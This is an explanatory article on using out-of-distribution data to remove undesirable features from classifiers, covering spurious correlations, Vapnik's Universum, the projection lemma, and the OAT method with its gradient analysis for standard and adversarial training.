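# Using out-of-distribution data to remove undesirable features, and the assumption that the features are shared

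## What does it mean to use unrelated data against undesirable features?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples and can come to rely on features that are irrelevant to the task. To counter this, some methods add pictures that belong to none of the classes and train the model to favour no class on them, so that any features these pictures share with the labelled examples have less influence on the prediction.

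### The camel in the desert

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the usual illustration, a thought experiment about a neural network that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most of camels show deserts, so the network can reach a low error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

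Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial image-tagging service recognised a cow on an Alpine pasture but missed or poorly labelled cows by the sea. They also measured the effect of changing location, using pictures from fixed, motion-triggered wildlife cameras. A network trained on pictures from ten cameras misclassified 19% of new pictures from those cameras and 41% of pictures from nine other cameras in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, so the background probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

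### Why a network uses the background

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. The response of one unit in a late layer of a neural network is such a number. One unit may respond to humps, for instance, and another to large areas of sand. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes, camel (y = +1) and cow (y = −1), the model predicts the sign of

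b + Σ w_f · f(x),

where f(x) is the value of feature f on picture x, w_f is its weight and b is a constant. A feature is useful, in the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, if it goes with the label on average: after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of y · f(x) must be at least some positive number ρ.

Neither that definition nor the training error depends on why the correlation exists. Suppose that 90% of the camels in the training set stand on sand and 90% of the cows on grass. The landscape alone then predicts the right label for 90% of the pictures. As long as the animal's shape leaves any doubt, some weight on the sand feature lowers the error further, so training puts weight there. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how simplicity bias adds to this effect. Networks tend to learn simple patterns, such as a background,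 rather than intricate ones, such as the shape of an object, even when both predict the label equally well. In a picture of a cow on a beach, the sand feature is still large and its weight is still positive, so the sum moves towards "camel".

Ordinary classifiers depend partly on backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) removed the objects from photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and trained models on the backgrounds alone. These models reached around 40–50% accuracy on nine broad classes, where guessing gives 11%. They also pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Models with ordinary ImageNet training were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class.

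Newer models show the same dependence. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds that fit them less and less well. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the best and the worst fit, and CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, followed the same trend. A minority of backgrounds, mostly human surroundings, had the opposite effect.

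However, a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of reliance on the background than it seems. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a model mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah even though it is attending to the animal, and correctly identifies a water ouzel because of the surrounding water. The background-only results are stronger evidence, since those pictures contain no object for the model to confuse with another.

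### Three kinds of undesirable feature

*Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Park, Song and colleagues) informally defines undesirable features as those not relevant to the target task. A desirable feature, such as an animal's shape when the task is to classify animals, indicates the class for a reason relevant to the task. Undesirable features are of three rather different kinds: spurious features, non-robust features and chance patterns.

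A spurious feature, such as the desert, goes with the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Which correlations count as spurious depends partly on purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. More often, the reason given was that the correlation fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80), or is one a person would not use (53). Some papers gave several reasons. In one of Bell and Wang's examples, an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a fish is labeled "tench". The angler counts as irrelevant only because ImageNet has no class for anglers.

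A non-robust feature also predicts the label, but a change to the input too small for people to notice can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features carry real information. They altered each training picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen other class, then labeled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a network trained on them classified unaltered test pictures well. The imperceptible patterns must therefore hold in new pictures too, and cannot be accidents of the training sample. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical pictures.

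A chance pattern is an accident of a particular training set. If the set holds twenty camels and fifteen of them happen to face left, then facing left predicts "camel" in that set and nowhere else. Statisticians would also call this correlation spurious, and Ye and colleagues list sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlations. A chance pattern still deserves a separate name because more data of the same kind would remove it, whereas a million more photographs by the same photographers would not remove the correlation between camels and desert backgrounds. Chance patterns are mainly a danger in small training sets, and Park and colleagues point out that large networks can fit even random labels.

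The three kinds of feature fail under different conditions. Chance patterns fail even on new pictures from the same source. Spurious features still work on those pictures but fail when the source changes. Non-robust features work until someone deliberately alters the picture.

A remedy for one kind of undesirable feature can even make another kind worse. The standard defence against non-robust features is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs slightly altered to make it err. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that two common versions, which limit the overall size of the alteration (its ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm), increased a simple linear model's reliance on spurious features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that a version that limits the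 change to each input value (the ℓ∞ norm) can instead reduce this reliance when the training data are only moderately biased.

The evidence for using outside data is stronger for chance patterns and non-robust features than for backgrounds such as the desert. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports larger gains with few labelled examples, or with adversarial training, than with ordinary training on a full dataset. Those are the settings in which chance patterns and non-robust features matter most. Higher accuracy on test pictures from the same source is poor evidence that a model has stopped relying on the desert, because a background that predicted the label in training still predicts it in the test. Dropping the background may even lower accuracy on those pictures. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on pictures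 with randomly swapped backgrounds, it did much better on new backgrounds but somewhat worse on unaltered pictures.

### What counts as out-of-distribution data

In-distribution data, or target data, are the labelled examples of the task that the model is meant to learn. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, for this method, are examples that belong to none of the task's classes. Training ignores any labels they have. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the OOD data that Lee and colleagues tried included house numbers, characters from *The Simpsons* and pictures of fashion products.

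Unlabelled pictures of the same classes, such as more photographs of cows and camels, are still in-distribution data. Researchers commonly use them by having a first model guess the labels and then training on the guesses. Lee and colleagues say that pictures of exactly the right classes are hard to obtain, and that the benefit depends heavily on how accurate the guesses are. OOD data needs no guessed labels, because every example gets the same training target.

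"OOD generalisation" refers to a test in which the classes stay the same while the circumstances change. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a model by its highest error over a large set of environments, most of which were not in its training data. Bell and Wang mention classifiers trained on photographs and tested on hand-drawn sketches of the same objects. A cow on a beach is out-of-distribution in this sense, but it cannot serve as OOD data for removing features because its correct label is "cow".

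### The strategy and its appeal

Developers mix OOD examples into the training data and penalise the model whenever it favours a class on them. Suppose the OOD data include pictures of empty dunes and desert roads. If the sand feature pushes the output towards "camel" on these pictures, the model is penalised, and training reduces the weight on sand. The hump feature stays close to zero on an empty dune, so its weight changes little. Training on the labelled photographs still rewards the features that distinguish the animals. Lee and colleagues' method, OAT, gives every OOD example the uniform label (probability 1/c for each of c classes). Park and colleagues' method, TAUFE, pushes the OOD examples' features just before the final layer to zero.

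The main attraction of using unrelated data is that nobody has to name the undesirable feature in advance, since it is often one that nobody would have thought of. Bell and Wang describe a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Its developers discovered only by inspecting the trained model that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Non-robust features are even harder to name because people cannot see them.

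A second advantage is that OOD data is easy to collect, because the examples need no labels and pictures of other things are plentiful. The images need some screening, because any camels left among them would train the model to make uncertain predictions about camels. To build one OOD set for CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of the ten", ran it on a collection of 80 million small images and kept the images it placed in the eleventh class with the most confidence.

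### Remedies that require a known bias

Most other remedies require developers to know what the bias is, or at least to have data that expose it. In group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), developers sort the training examples into groups by class and background, then minimise the error of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting birds onto pictures of water and land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO with early stopping reached 86.0% on the worst group, but it required a group label for every training example. Arjovsky and colleagues' method replaces group labels with several training environments in which the strength of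 the correlation varies, such as one country where 80% of the cows stand on grass and another where 90% do.

Background swapping removes the need for counterexamples. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) train a second network to separate foreground from background, which takes only a few hundred marked pictures, and then recombine the pieces. When they repeated the Waterbirds test without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water in the training set, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, while background swapping finished 13.1 points ahead of the next-best method. But background swapping assumes the bias is in the background, so it can't remove a misleading pattern in the plumage, which moves with the bird. Even a plain instruction to a model has to name the bias, and when they told Qwen3-VL,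 a large vision-language model, to ignore the background, it still scored 70.6% on the worst group against 86.5% overall.

Park and colleagues object that each of these remedies works only against the bias it was designed to remove. This objection is strong for features that people cannot perceive. When the bias is known, however, a targeted remedy is probably better, because developers can directly check its effect on that bias. Training on outside data does not require knowing the bias, but it assumes that the outside data shares the undesirable features.

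### The shared-features assumption

The assumption is that the undesirable features of the target data also occur in the OOD data, while the desirable ones do not. In the slides for their paper, Lee and colleagues state the first half as "Undesirable features are shared among diverse image datasets". The second half matters just as much, because an OOD set full of llamas would share long necks and long legs with the camels, and training on it would weaken features the classifier should use.

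## Why does asking for no answer on outside data remove a feature from a linear classifier?

The shared-features assumption is easiest to study in a linear classifier, which is only a weighted sum of given features. A short proof shows exactly which features the outside data remove from it. The proof comes from research on support vector machines, where training on examples from outside the task began.

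### Vapnik's Universum

A Universum, a term coined by Vladimir Vapnik, is a set of examples that come from the same setting as a two-class task but belong to neither class. If the task is to tell handwritten 5s from 8s, the other digits can serve as a Universum, and so can letters. Sinz (2007), in *A priori Knowledge from Non-Examples*, traces the idea to a book Vapnik published more than ten years earlier. Weston, Collobert and colleagues (2006) introduced the first algorithm in *Inference with the Universum*, where they present the Universum as a way to supply prior knowledge. People can rarely say in advance which classifiers are plausible, but they can often collect examples relevant to the problem.

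Vapnik's argument was about choosing between classifiers and did not mention removing features. He groups together classifiers that give the same labels to the training examples. A Universum example is a contradiction for a group if the group's classifiers disagree about the example's class. In *Noninductive Methods of Inference* (2006), Vapnik recommends the group that fits the training data well and has the most contradictions. He paraphrases this as advice to "try to avoid extra generalizations on the Universum". If two groups are equally accurate, and every classifier in one calls an empty dune a camel while those in the other disagree about it, the rule favors the group that disagrees.

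The usual argument for support vector machines includes a bound on the error on new examples. Weston and colleagues had no such bound for contradictions and left finding one as an open problem.

### The training objective

Vapnik's idea was hard to turn into an efficient algorithm, so instead of counting contradictions, Weston and colleagues trained the classifier to give Universum examples scores near zero. They chose this because a small change to the classifier can flip the predicted class of an example whose score is near zero.

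Let x be the list of an example's features and w the list of weights, so that the score is s(x) = w · x + b. As before, a positive score means "camel" (y = +1) and a negative one "cow" (y = −1). With labelled examples x_i and Universum examples z_j, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i s(x_i)) + C_U Σ_j max(0, |s(z_j)| − ε).

The first two terms make up an ordinary support vector machine (SVM). The term ½‖w‖² is half the sum of the squared weights, and keeping it small widens the margin, the gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. The second term is a penalty on labelled examples, which is zero when an example's score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

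The new third term penalises a Universum example whenever its score is further from zero than a small tolerance ε, whichever class the score favours. With ε = 0, every nonzero score is penalised. The constants C and C_U set the weight of the labelled examples and the Universum respectively, and C_U = 0 gives the ordinary SVM.

Weston and colleagues enter each Universum example twice, once with each label, and run a slightly modified SVM program. The opposite labels together pull the example's score towards zero. OAT's uniform label has much the same effect on a network with many classes.

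Sinz warns that if the algorithm performs well, it might be because of this simplification and have little to do with Vapnik's idea. An explanation of the algorithm therefore has to start from the objective itself.

### The projection lemma

*An Analysis of Inference with the Universum* (Sinz, Chapelle and colleagues, 2007) gives such an explanation, starting with the extreme case in which C_U is infinite and ε is zero. Training is then equivalent to removing the training data's components along the directions in which the Universum varies, and training an ordinary SVM on what remains. The proof takes four steps.

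1. An infinite penalty rules out every classifier that gives any Universum example a score other than zero. So w · z_j + b = 0 for every j.
2. Pick one Universum example, z_0, and subtract its equation from each of the others. The constant b cancels, which leaves w · (z_j − z_0) = 0. The weights are therefore perpendicular to every difference between Universum examples, and to every combination of such differences. Call the set of all these combinations D.
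3. Split each labelled example into two parts, x_i = p_i + d_i, where d_i lies in D and p_i is perpendicular to D. Since w · d_i = 0, the score of x_i equals the score of p_i. The labelled examples affect the objective only through their scores, so replacing x_i with p_i changes nothing.
4. An ordinary SVM trained on the p_i would not put any weight along D anyway, because such weight would increase ‖w‖² without changing a single score. The constraint on the direction of w can therefore go, and what remains is an ordinary SVM on the projected data.

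Strictly, the equivalence also requires b = −w · z_0, a condition the lemma omits. Step 1 fixes b at this value, whereas an ordinary SVM learns b from the training data. After the projection, all Universum examples fall on a single point, and the decision boundary must pass through it. This does no harm if the point lies midway between the classes, but if it lies well to one side, the boundary is badly placed even though the weights have the right direction.

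### An example with two features

Suppose each picture has two features, shape and background. Positive shape values indicate a camel, and positive background values indicate sand. The training set has a camel on sand at (1, 2) and a cow on grass at (−1, −2). Both features separate the two animals perfectly, but the background values are twice as large.

The ordinary SVM finds the smallest weights that give the camel a score of at least +1 and the cow a score of at most −1. The solution is w = (0.2, 0.4) with b = 0, which gives the camel a score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The background gets twice the weight of the shape because a larger feature needs less weight to reach the required score. A camel on grass, at (1, −2), scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model misclassifies it as a cow.

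Now add two Universum pictures without any animal, an empty dune at (0, 2) and an empty meadow at (0, −2). With the hard constraint, both have to score zero:

2w_background + b = 0 and −2w_background + b = 0.

Together these equations force w_background and b to be zero. Shape alone must then separate the animals, which takes a weight of 1, so w = (1, 0). The camel on grass now scores +1, and the model classifies it correctly.

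The training set contained no camel on grass, so the information that the background was irrelevant came entirely from the choice of Universum, whose two pictures have different backgrounds but the same shape value. The weight on shape rose from 0.2 to 1 because the labelled examples still required a score of 1 and shape was the only feature left to provide it.

### The soft version

A hard constraint is often too strict. If the Universum varies even slightly in every direction, D is the whole space and all the weights must be zero. A few hundred real photographs could easily have this effect on a linear classifier with a few hundred features. A finite C_U allows some non-zero scores on the Universum in exchange for a better fit to the labelled examples.

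In the example, suppose C is large enough to keep the two animals' scores at +1 and −1. The background weight is then 0.4 − 0.8C_U, which reaches zero at C_U = 0.5. The camel on grass scores −0.6 + 3.2C_U, so the model already classifies it correctly once C_U exceeds about 0.19. At C_U = 0.25, the weights on shape and background are 0.6 and 0.2, and the camel scores +0.2 because the background lowers the score by less than the shape raises it.

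For the general case, Sinz and colleagues show that the Universum term, with ε = 0, is at least C_U times

min over b of Σ_j |w · z_j + b|.

This sum measures how far the weighted feature totals of the Universum examples spread around their median. Training therefore favours weights that make this spread small, and the spread shrinks to zero as C_U goes to infinity.

A variant with squared penalties makes the effect on each feature easier to see. Weston and colleagues calculate that, for a Universum with mean zero, the average squared score is wᵀMw + b², where M is the covariance matrix of the Universum's features. If the features are uncorrelated, this becomes

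Σ_k v_k w_k² + b²,

where v_k is the variance of feature k in the Universum. Weight on a feature that varies a lot in the outside data is expensive, while weight on a feature that is always zero there costs nothing. The formula contains no information about which features are desirable. If an animal's shape varies in the Universum, training penalises the shape in the same way as the background.

The squared version also shows why the position of the Universum matters. Sinz and colleagues split the squared penalty into the spread of the Universum around its own mean and a term that depends on how far that mean lies from the midpoint between the two classes. Either part can dominate, depending on the data.

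### A test with artificial data

Sinz and colleagues checked this analysis on generated data with two classes and 50 features. The first two features separated the classes well, with a standard deviation of only 0.08 within each class. The other 48 were mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 10. The training sets ranged from 20 to 500 labelled examples.

In one series of tests, the Universum's variation in the 48 noisy features stayed at 10, while its variation in the two useful features rose from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10. The Universum helped most when it varied little in the useful features. When it varied equally in all fifty features, the results approached those of an ordinary SVM. Equal variation penalizes weight on every feature equally, which the term ½‖w‖² already does.

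In another series of experiments, Sinz and colleagues shifted the Universum from the middle towards one of the classes. The benefit faded as the shift grew, though less than it had with equal variation. They suspect it faded less because the shift was small compared with the large variation in the noisy features.

The best Universum in these tests matches the shared-features assumption, because it shares the useless features with the labelled data and hardly shares the useful ones. But Sinz and colleagues built the data that way, and with real data nobody knows beforehand which features are useful.

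### Handwritten digits

The standard test on real data is telling 5s from 8s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Most of these experiments use a kernel, a fixed formula that in effect computes many new features from the pixels. The classifier is linear in those new features, so the lemma still applies, but "feature" no longer means a single pixel.

Sinz and colleagues trained on 1,000 labelled 5s and 8s and used one other digit at a time as the Universum. They also recorded the average score that an ordinary SVM, trained only on the 5s and 8s, gave each of these other digits.

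| Universum | Test error | Average score from the ordinary SVM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.419% | – |
| Digit 3 | 1.051% | −0.031 |
| Digit 6 | 1.111% | 0.063 |
| Digit 9 | 1.226% | −0.360 |
| Digit 0 | 1.234% | 0.406 |
| Digit 4 | 1.246% | −0.256 |
| Digit 1 | 1.313% | −0.708 |
| Digit 7 | 1.338% | −0.165 |
| Digit 2 | 1.399% | −0.539 |

Every digit lowered the error, by amounts ranging from almost nothing for the 2 to about a quarter for the 3. The two best digits were the two whose average scores were closest to zero, so they lie between the 5s and the 8s. Across all eight digits, the correlation between the test error and the distance of the average score from zero was 0.71. The 7 is an exception, with the third-smallest distance but the second-highest error, so distance explains only part of the result.

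Weston and colleagues had already found the 3 and the 6 most useful, and they explain this in terms of features. A 3 contains most of the strokes that 5s and 8s have in common. These strokes do little to distinguish the two digits, and the Universum lowers their weight. Handwritten 3s also vary in slant and position, as 5s and 8s do, so the penalty also applies to features sensitive to these changes.

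On this account, the digit tests mostly concern chance patterns. A stroke that is equally common in both classes doesn't help distinguish them, so an SVM would give it weight only because of chance correlations in the training sample. The test digits came from the same collection as the training digits, so the experiments provide little evidence about spurious features like the desert.

With 500 labelled digits, using images of random pixels as the Universum reduced the error only from 1.96% to 1.95%, while using a mixture of all the other digits reduced it to 1.60%. This fits the analysis, since independent random pixels vary equally in every direction. An outside dataset has to resemble the task in some way to remove specific features.

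### How the gain depends on the data

It is less clear how the benefit depends on the number of labelled examples. In a test on Reuters news articles, Weston and colleagues lowered the error from 21.1% to 15.7% with 50 labelled articles, but with 1,000 the error was 7.6% with or without the Universum. This is expected if the Universum removes chance patterns, since more labelled data would remove them anyway. But with 3,000 labelled digits, the mixture of other digits still reduced the error from 0.83% to 0.55%, a larger proportional reduction than with 500.

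Cherkassky, Dhar and Dai (2011), in *Practical Conditions for Effectiveness of the Universum Learning*, found a similar pattern. With 1,000 labelled digits, using 3s as the Universum lowered the error from 1.47% to 1.01%, while 1s lowered it only to 1.31%. With 100 labelled digits, the 3s made little difference (4.78% against 4.54%).

One proposed check before using a Universum is to train an ordinary SVM and look at the scores it gives to the Universum examples. The scores should lie symmetrically around zero and spread widely across the margin. If they cluster near zero, the classifier makes little use of anything that varies in the Universum, so there is little to remove. The check takes little computation, but it doesn't show whether a feature that produces a wide spread is undesirable.

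Dhar, Cherkassky and Shah (2018), in *Multiclass Universum SVM*, extended the method to more than two classes and also found that the results depended on the choice of data. Their task was to distinguish German speed-limit signs for 30, 70 and 80. A Universum of 1,000 pictures of various other traffic signs barely reduced the error, from 7.54% to 7.3%. Using 1,000 pictures of the priority-road sign alone reduced it to 5.51%. They chose that sign because it performed best among several candidates, so the figure probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. A more recent variant is *Granular Ball Twin Support Vector Machine with Universum Data* (2024).

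### Brain signals

Sinz and colleagues also tried the method on a task where they could use scientific knowledge to design the Universum. The classifier had to work out from electrical brain recordings whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand. The relevant signal comes from the motor cortex at about 10–12 Hz. Visual activity produces signals in the same range, and these signals are an obvious candidate for an undesirable feature.

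One Universum consisted of recordings from a third condition of the experiment, in which people did not imagine any movement. Sinz and colleagues made the other by keeping only the components of the labelled recordings that came largely from the visual cortex, so it should contain the undesirable signals and little else.

Neither Universum produced a statistically significant improvement for any of the six people tested. The largest change came from the visual-cortex Universum, which lowered one person's error from 35.3% to 27.7%, and for several people nothing changed. Each comparison used only ten error scores, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Sinz and colleagues suggest that the separation into components was imperfect and left some information about the imagined movement in the "visual" part. If so, the Universum shared desirable features with the task, even though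 they had designed it to avoid this.

They conclude that a good Universum should vary in the directions the classifier ought to ignore and lie between the two classes. It "cannot be an arbitrary backdrop as the name might suggest", so developers have to choose it carefully.

### From support vector machines to deep networks

In *Universum Prescription*, Zhang and LeCun (2017) applied the idea to deep networks. During training, they gave each labelled picture a fixed chance of being replaced by an outside picture (20% in the main CIFAR tests), and they compared three ways to represent "none of the above". The first was the uniform label, which OAT later adopted. The second was a "dustbin", an extra class for all outside pictures. The third was also an extra class, but with a fixed score instead of learned weights.

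The dustbin worked best throughout. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the test error from 7.02% to 6.66%, whereas the uniform label raised it to 7.59%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the uniform label lowered the error from 37.58% to 36.23%, but the dustbin lowered it to 32.84%. The uniform label, the simplest way to adapt the Universum to a deep network, was therefore not reliably better than ordinary training.

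Zhang and LeCun's main condition, the "universum assumption", is that a negligible share of the outside pictures belong to the task's classes. This may not hold for STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training pictures and comes with 100,000 unlabelled ones, some of which may show the task's classes. When Zhang and LeCun used the unlabelled pictures as outside data, the uniform label raised the error from 31.16% to 36.54%. When they used pictures from a collection of 80 million small images, the error fell to 30.15%. The second collection was also far larger, so the overlap in classes may not account for the whole difference.

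Their theoretical argument doesn't involve particular features either. Forcing a network to give the same output on all outside pictures limits the range of functions it can learn, which reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns in the training set. The projection lemma does involve particular features, but it assumes they are fixed. A deep network learns its features during training, so the lemma applies only to the final layer while the earlier layers stay fixed.

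The universum assumption is also weaker than the shared-features assumption, because it is only about the classes of the outside pictures. Random noise satisfies it, yet noise barely improved Weston and colleagues' SVM.

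## How does the uniform label work in a neural network?

Zhang and LeCun's experiments with the uniform label gave mixed results, and their theory did not cover which features the label affects. In 2021, Lee and colleagues used the label again in OAT (out-of-distribution data augmented training). They added an analysis of which weights the label changes and a version of the method for adversarial training.

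### The loss for an outside picture

A network for c classes computes one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores s_1, …, s_c into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j). Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −Σ_k t_k log p_k, where t_k is the target probability of class k. For a picture labelled "camel", the target is 1 for "camel" and 0 for every other class. For an OOD picture, OAT sets every t_k to 1/c.

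The derivative of the loss with respect to the score s_k is p_k − 1/c. A training step therefore lowers the score of any class with more than an equal share of the probability and raises the others. With three classes and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the derivatives are about +0.45, −0.23 and −0.23. *AOE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, uses this derivative to prove that the uniform label shrinks the difference between any two unequal scores.

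The loss is smallest when all the scores are equal, whatever their common value. So a feature can respond strongly to an outside picture without increasing the loss, as long as the final layer gives it the same weight for every class.

### The two objectives

OAT has a standard version, OAT-S, and an adversarial version, OAT-A. Let L(x, t) be the loss on picture x with target t, and let u be the uniform label. OAT-S minimises

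average over target data of L(x, y) + α · average over OOD data of L(x_o, u).

OAT-A minimises the same sum after the worst small alteration of every picture:

average over target data of max_δ L(x + δ, y) + α · average over OOD data of max_δ L(x_o + δ, u).

In the CIFAR experiments, the alteration δ may change each colour value of each pixel by at most about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The worst alteration of a labelled picture is the one that most lowers the probability the network assigns to the right class. An out-of-distribution picture has no right class, so its worst alteration is the one that makes the network assign the highest possible probability to some class.

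The number α sets how much weight the outside data get. Lee and colleagues used α = 1 in their main CIFAR experiments, but 0.2 or 0.1 in standard training on all the images in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Raising α from 1 to 5 made the CIFAR-10 network more robust to one attack and less robust to another.

### Choosing the outside pictures

The preferred OOD source was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. The selection procedure came from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), who used it in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* to find in-distribution rather than OOD pictures. They trained a classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 plus an eleventh class of a million random pictures whose keywords did not appear in CIFAR-10. For each of the ten classes, they then kept the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigned to it most confidently.

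Lee and colleagues instead took their pictures from the top of the eleventh class, one million for OAT-A and five million for OAT-S.

This screening keeps cats and trucks out of the OOD set, but it could also exclude useful pictures. A selection classifier that itself relies on backgrounds might classify an empty sky as an aeroplane and exclude it, even though such a picture could help train the network to ignore the sky.

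This source is no longer officially available. The Next Web (2020) reported that MIT had withdrawn the collection over its derogatory categories and offensive images, and had asked researchers to delete their copies.

### One training step

Each step of OAT processes a batch of n pictures, with n = 128 in most of the CIFAR experiments.

1. Draw n/2 labelled pictures and n/2 OOD pictures at random.
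2. Give every OOD picture the uniform label.
3. For OAT-A, alter all n pictures to raise their losses, within the permitted limit. For OAT-S, leave them as they are.
4. Multiply the losses of the labelled pictures by 1/2 and those of the OOD pictures by α/2, and combine them into one average.
5. Change all the network's parameters by a small step that lowers this average.

Lee and colleagues used the same batch size and number of training steps for every model they compared. A network trained with OAT is therefore trained on half as many labelled pictures as one trained without it, so more training on the task can't explain a gain in accuracy.

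### Why the undesirable weight shrinks

Lee and colleagues explain the method using a two-class model with one desirable feature z_1 and one undesirable feature z_2. The earlier layers compute both features and stay fixed. The model's probability of "camel" is σ(s), where s = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

On OOD data, the features follow normal distributions:

z_1 ~ N(0, a) and z_2 ~ N(κq, b), with a much smaller than b.

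Here q is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and κ is a positive constant. If z_2 responds to landscape, q could indicate whether an outside picture shows sand or grass. The undesirable feature has the same distribution as in the target data. The desirable feature has mean zero because the outside pictures contain no camels or cows, and a small variance because training has made it respond to those animals.

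With a target probability t for "camel", the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is σ(s) − t. The score changes with w_2 at the rate z_2, so the derivative with respect to w_2 is (σ(s) − t) · z_2. The uniform label sets t = 1/2. If the model hardly uses the desirable feature, w_1 z_1 is negligible, and the average gradient is

E[(σ(w_2 z_2) − 1/2) · z_2].

Suppose w_2 is positive. Then σ(w_2 z_2) is above 1/2 when z_2 is positive and below 1/2 when z_2 is negative. The two factors always have the same sign, so the average is positive. Training subtracts the gradient from the weight, so w_2 falls. If w_2 is negative, the same argument shows that it rises. The gradient is zero only when w_2 is zero.

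For example, let w_2 = 1 and let z_2 be 2 or −2. Since σ(2) ≈ 0.88, the gradient for z_2 = 2 is 0.38 × 2 ≈ 0.76. For z_2 = −2 it is −0.38 × −2, also about 0.76. With a step size of 0.1, one step therefore lowers w_2 from 1 to about 0.92, whichever landscape the picture shows. The steps get smaller as the weight shrinks, and at w_2 = 0.1 the gradient is only about 0.1.

The desirable weight barely changes. Its average gradient is approximately E[σ(w_2 z_2) − 1/2] · E[z_1], which is zero because z_1 has mean zero. Even if the model does use the desirable feature, the gradient is small as long as that feature hardly varies. With w_1 = w_2 = 1 and z_1 equal to 0.2 or −0.2 at random, the gradient for w_1 is about 0.004, less than a hundredth of the gradient for w_2.

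This is close to the effect of the Universum on a support vector machine. With two classes, the loss of an outside picture under the uniform label equals log(2 cosh(s/2)). Near s = 0 this is roughly log 2 + s²/8, so for uncorrelated features with mean zero the average penalty is about

(1/8) Σ_k v_k w_k² plus a constant,

where v_k is again the variance of feature k in the outside data. Apart from the factor, this is the penalty from the squared version of the Universum. For large scores the loss grows in a straight line, like the original Universum penalty.

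In this model, giving every outside picture the same label, whatever its landscape, removes the undesirable feature. That feature has mean zero over all the outside pictures, so the term t · E[z_2] drops out and any fixed target, not just 1/2, gives the same average gradient for w_2. The uniform label has an advantage in a model with a constant term b, which Lee and colleagues leave out. Such a model would learn to favour "camel" in general if every outside picture had that label.

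### The opposing effect of the labelled data

The outside data make up only half of each batch, and training on the labelled half may still increase the weight on the undesirable feature. Suppose the background is the only feature, with value 2 for every camel and −2 for every cow, and the outside pictures have the same two values. Training on labelled data alone would raise the background weight without limit. With OAT, the weight settles at about 0.55 when α = 1 and about 0.17 when α = 5. It never reaches zero because the background is the only feature that separates camels from cows.

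Now suppose a shape feature also separates them and is zero on every OOD picture. The OOD data doesn't penalise the weight on shape, so that weight can grow. Once shape alone gives confident and correct predictions, reducing the weight on the background barely raises the loss on the labelled pictures, and that weight does fall towards zero. So the uniform label needs a desirable feature that can replace the background.

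### The theorems for adversarial training

For OAT-A, Lee and colleagues use one robust feature and d non-robust ones. On OOD data, the robust feature has mean zero and a small variance, while each non-robust feature has mean ηq and variance 1, where η measures how strongly the non-robust features correlate with the hidden label q. The starting classifier gives the robust feature a weight of 0 and each non-robust feature a weight of 1/d.

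Theorem 1 describes how the attack changes the features of an out-of-distribution image. The attack raises the loss fastest by moving each feature in the direction that strengthens the class the model already favours. The non-robust features decide that class, so it usually matches q. The attack shifts each non-robust feature by about λq, where λ depends on the permitted size of the alteration. The robust feature has no weight and does not move on average.

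Theorem 2 gives the resulting gradients. After the attack, the model is almost certain of one class, so σ(s) − 1/2 is approximately q/2. The average value of a non-robust feature is now (η + λ)q. Multiplying the two, and using q² = 1, gives a gradient of

(η + λ)/2 for each non-robust weight and about 0 for the robust weight.

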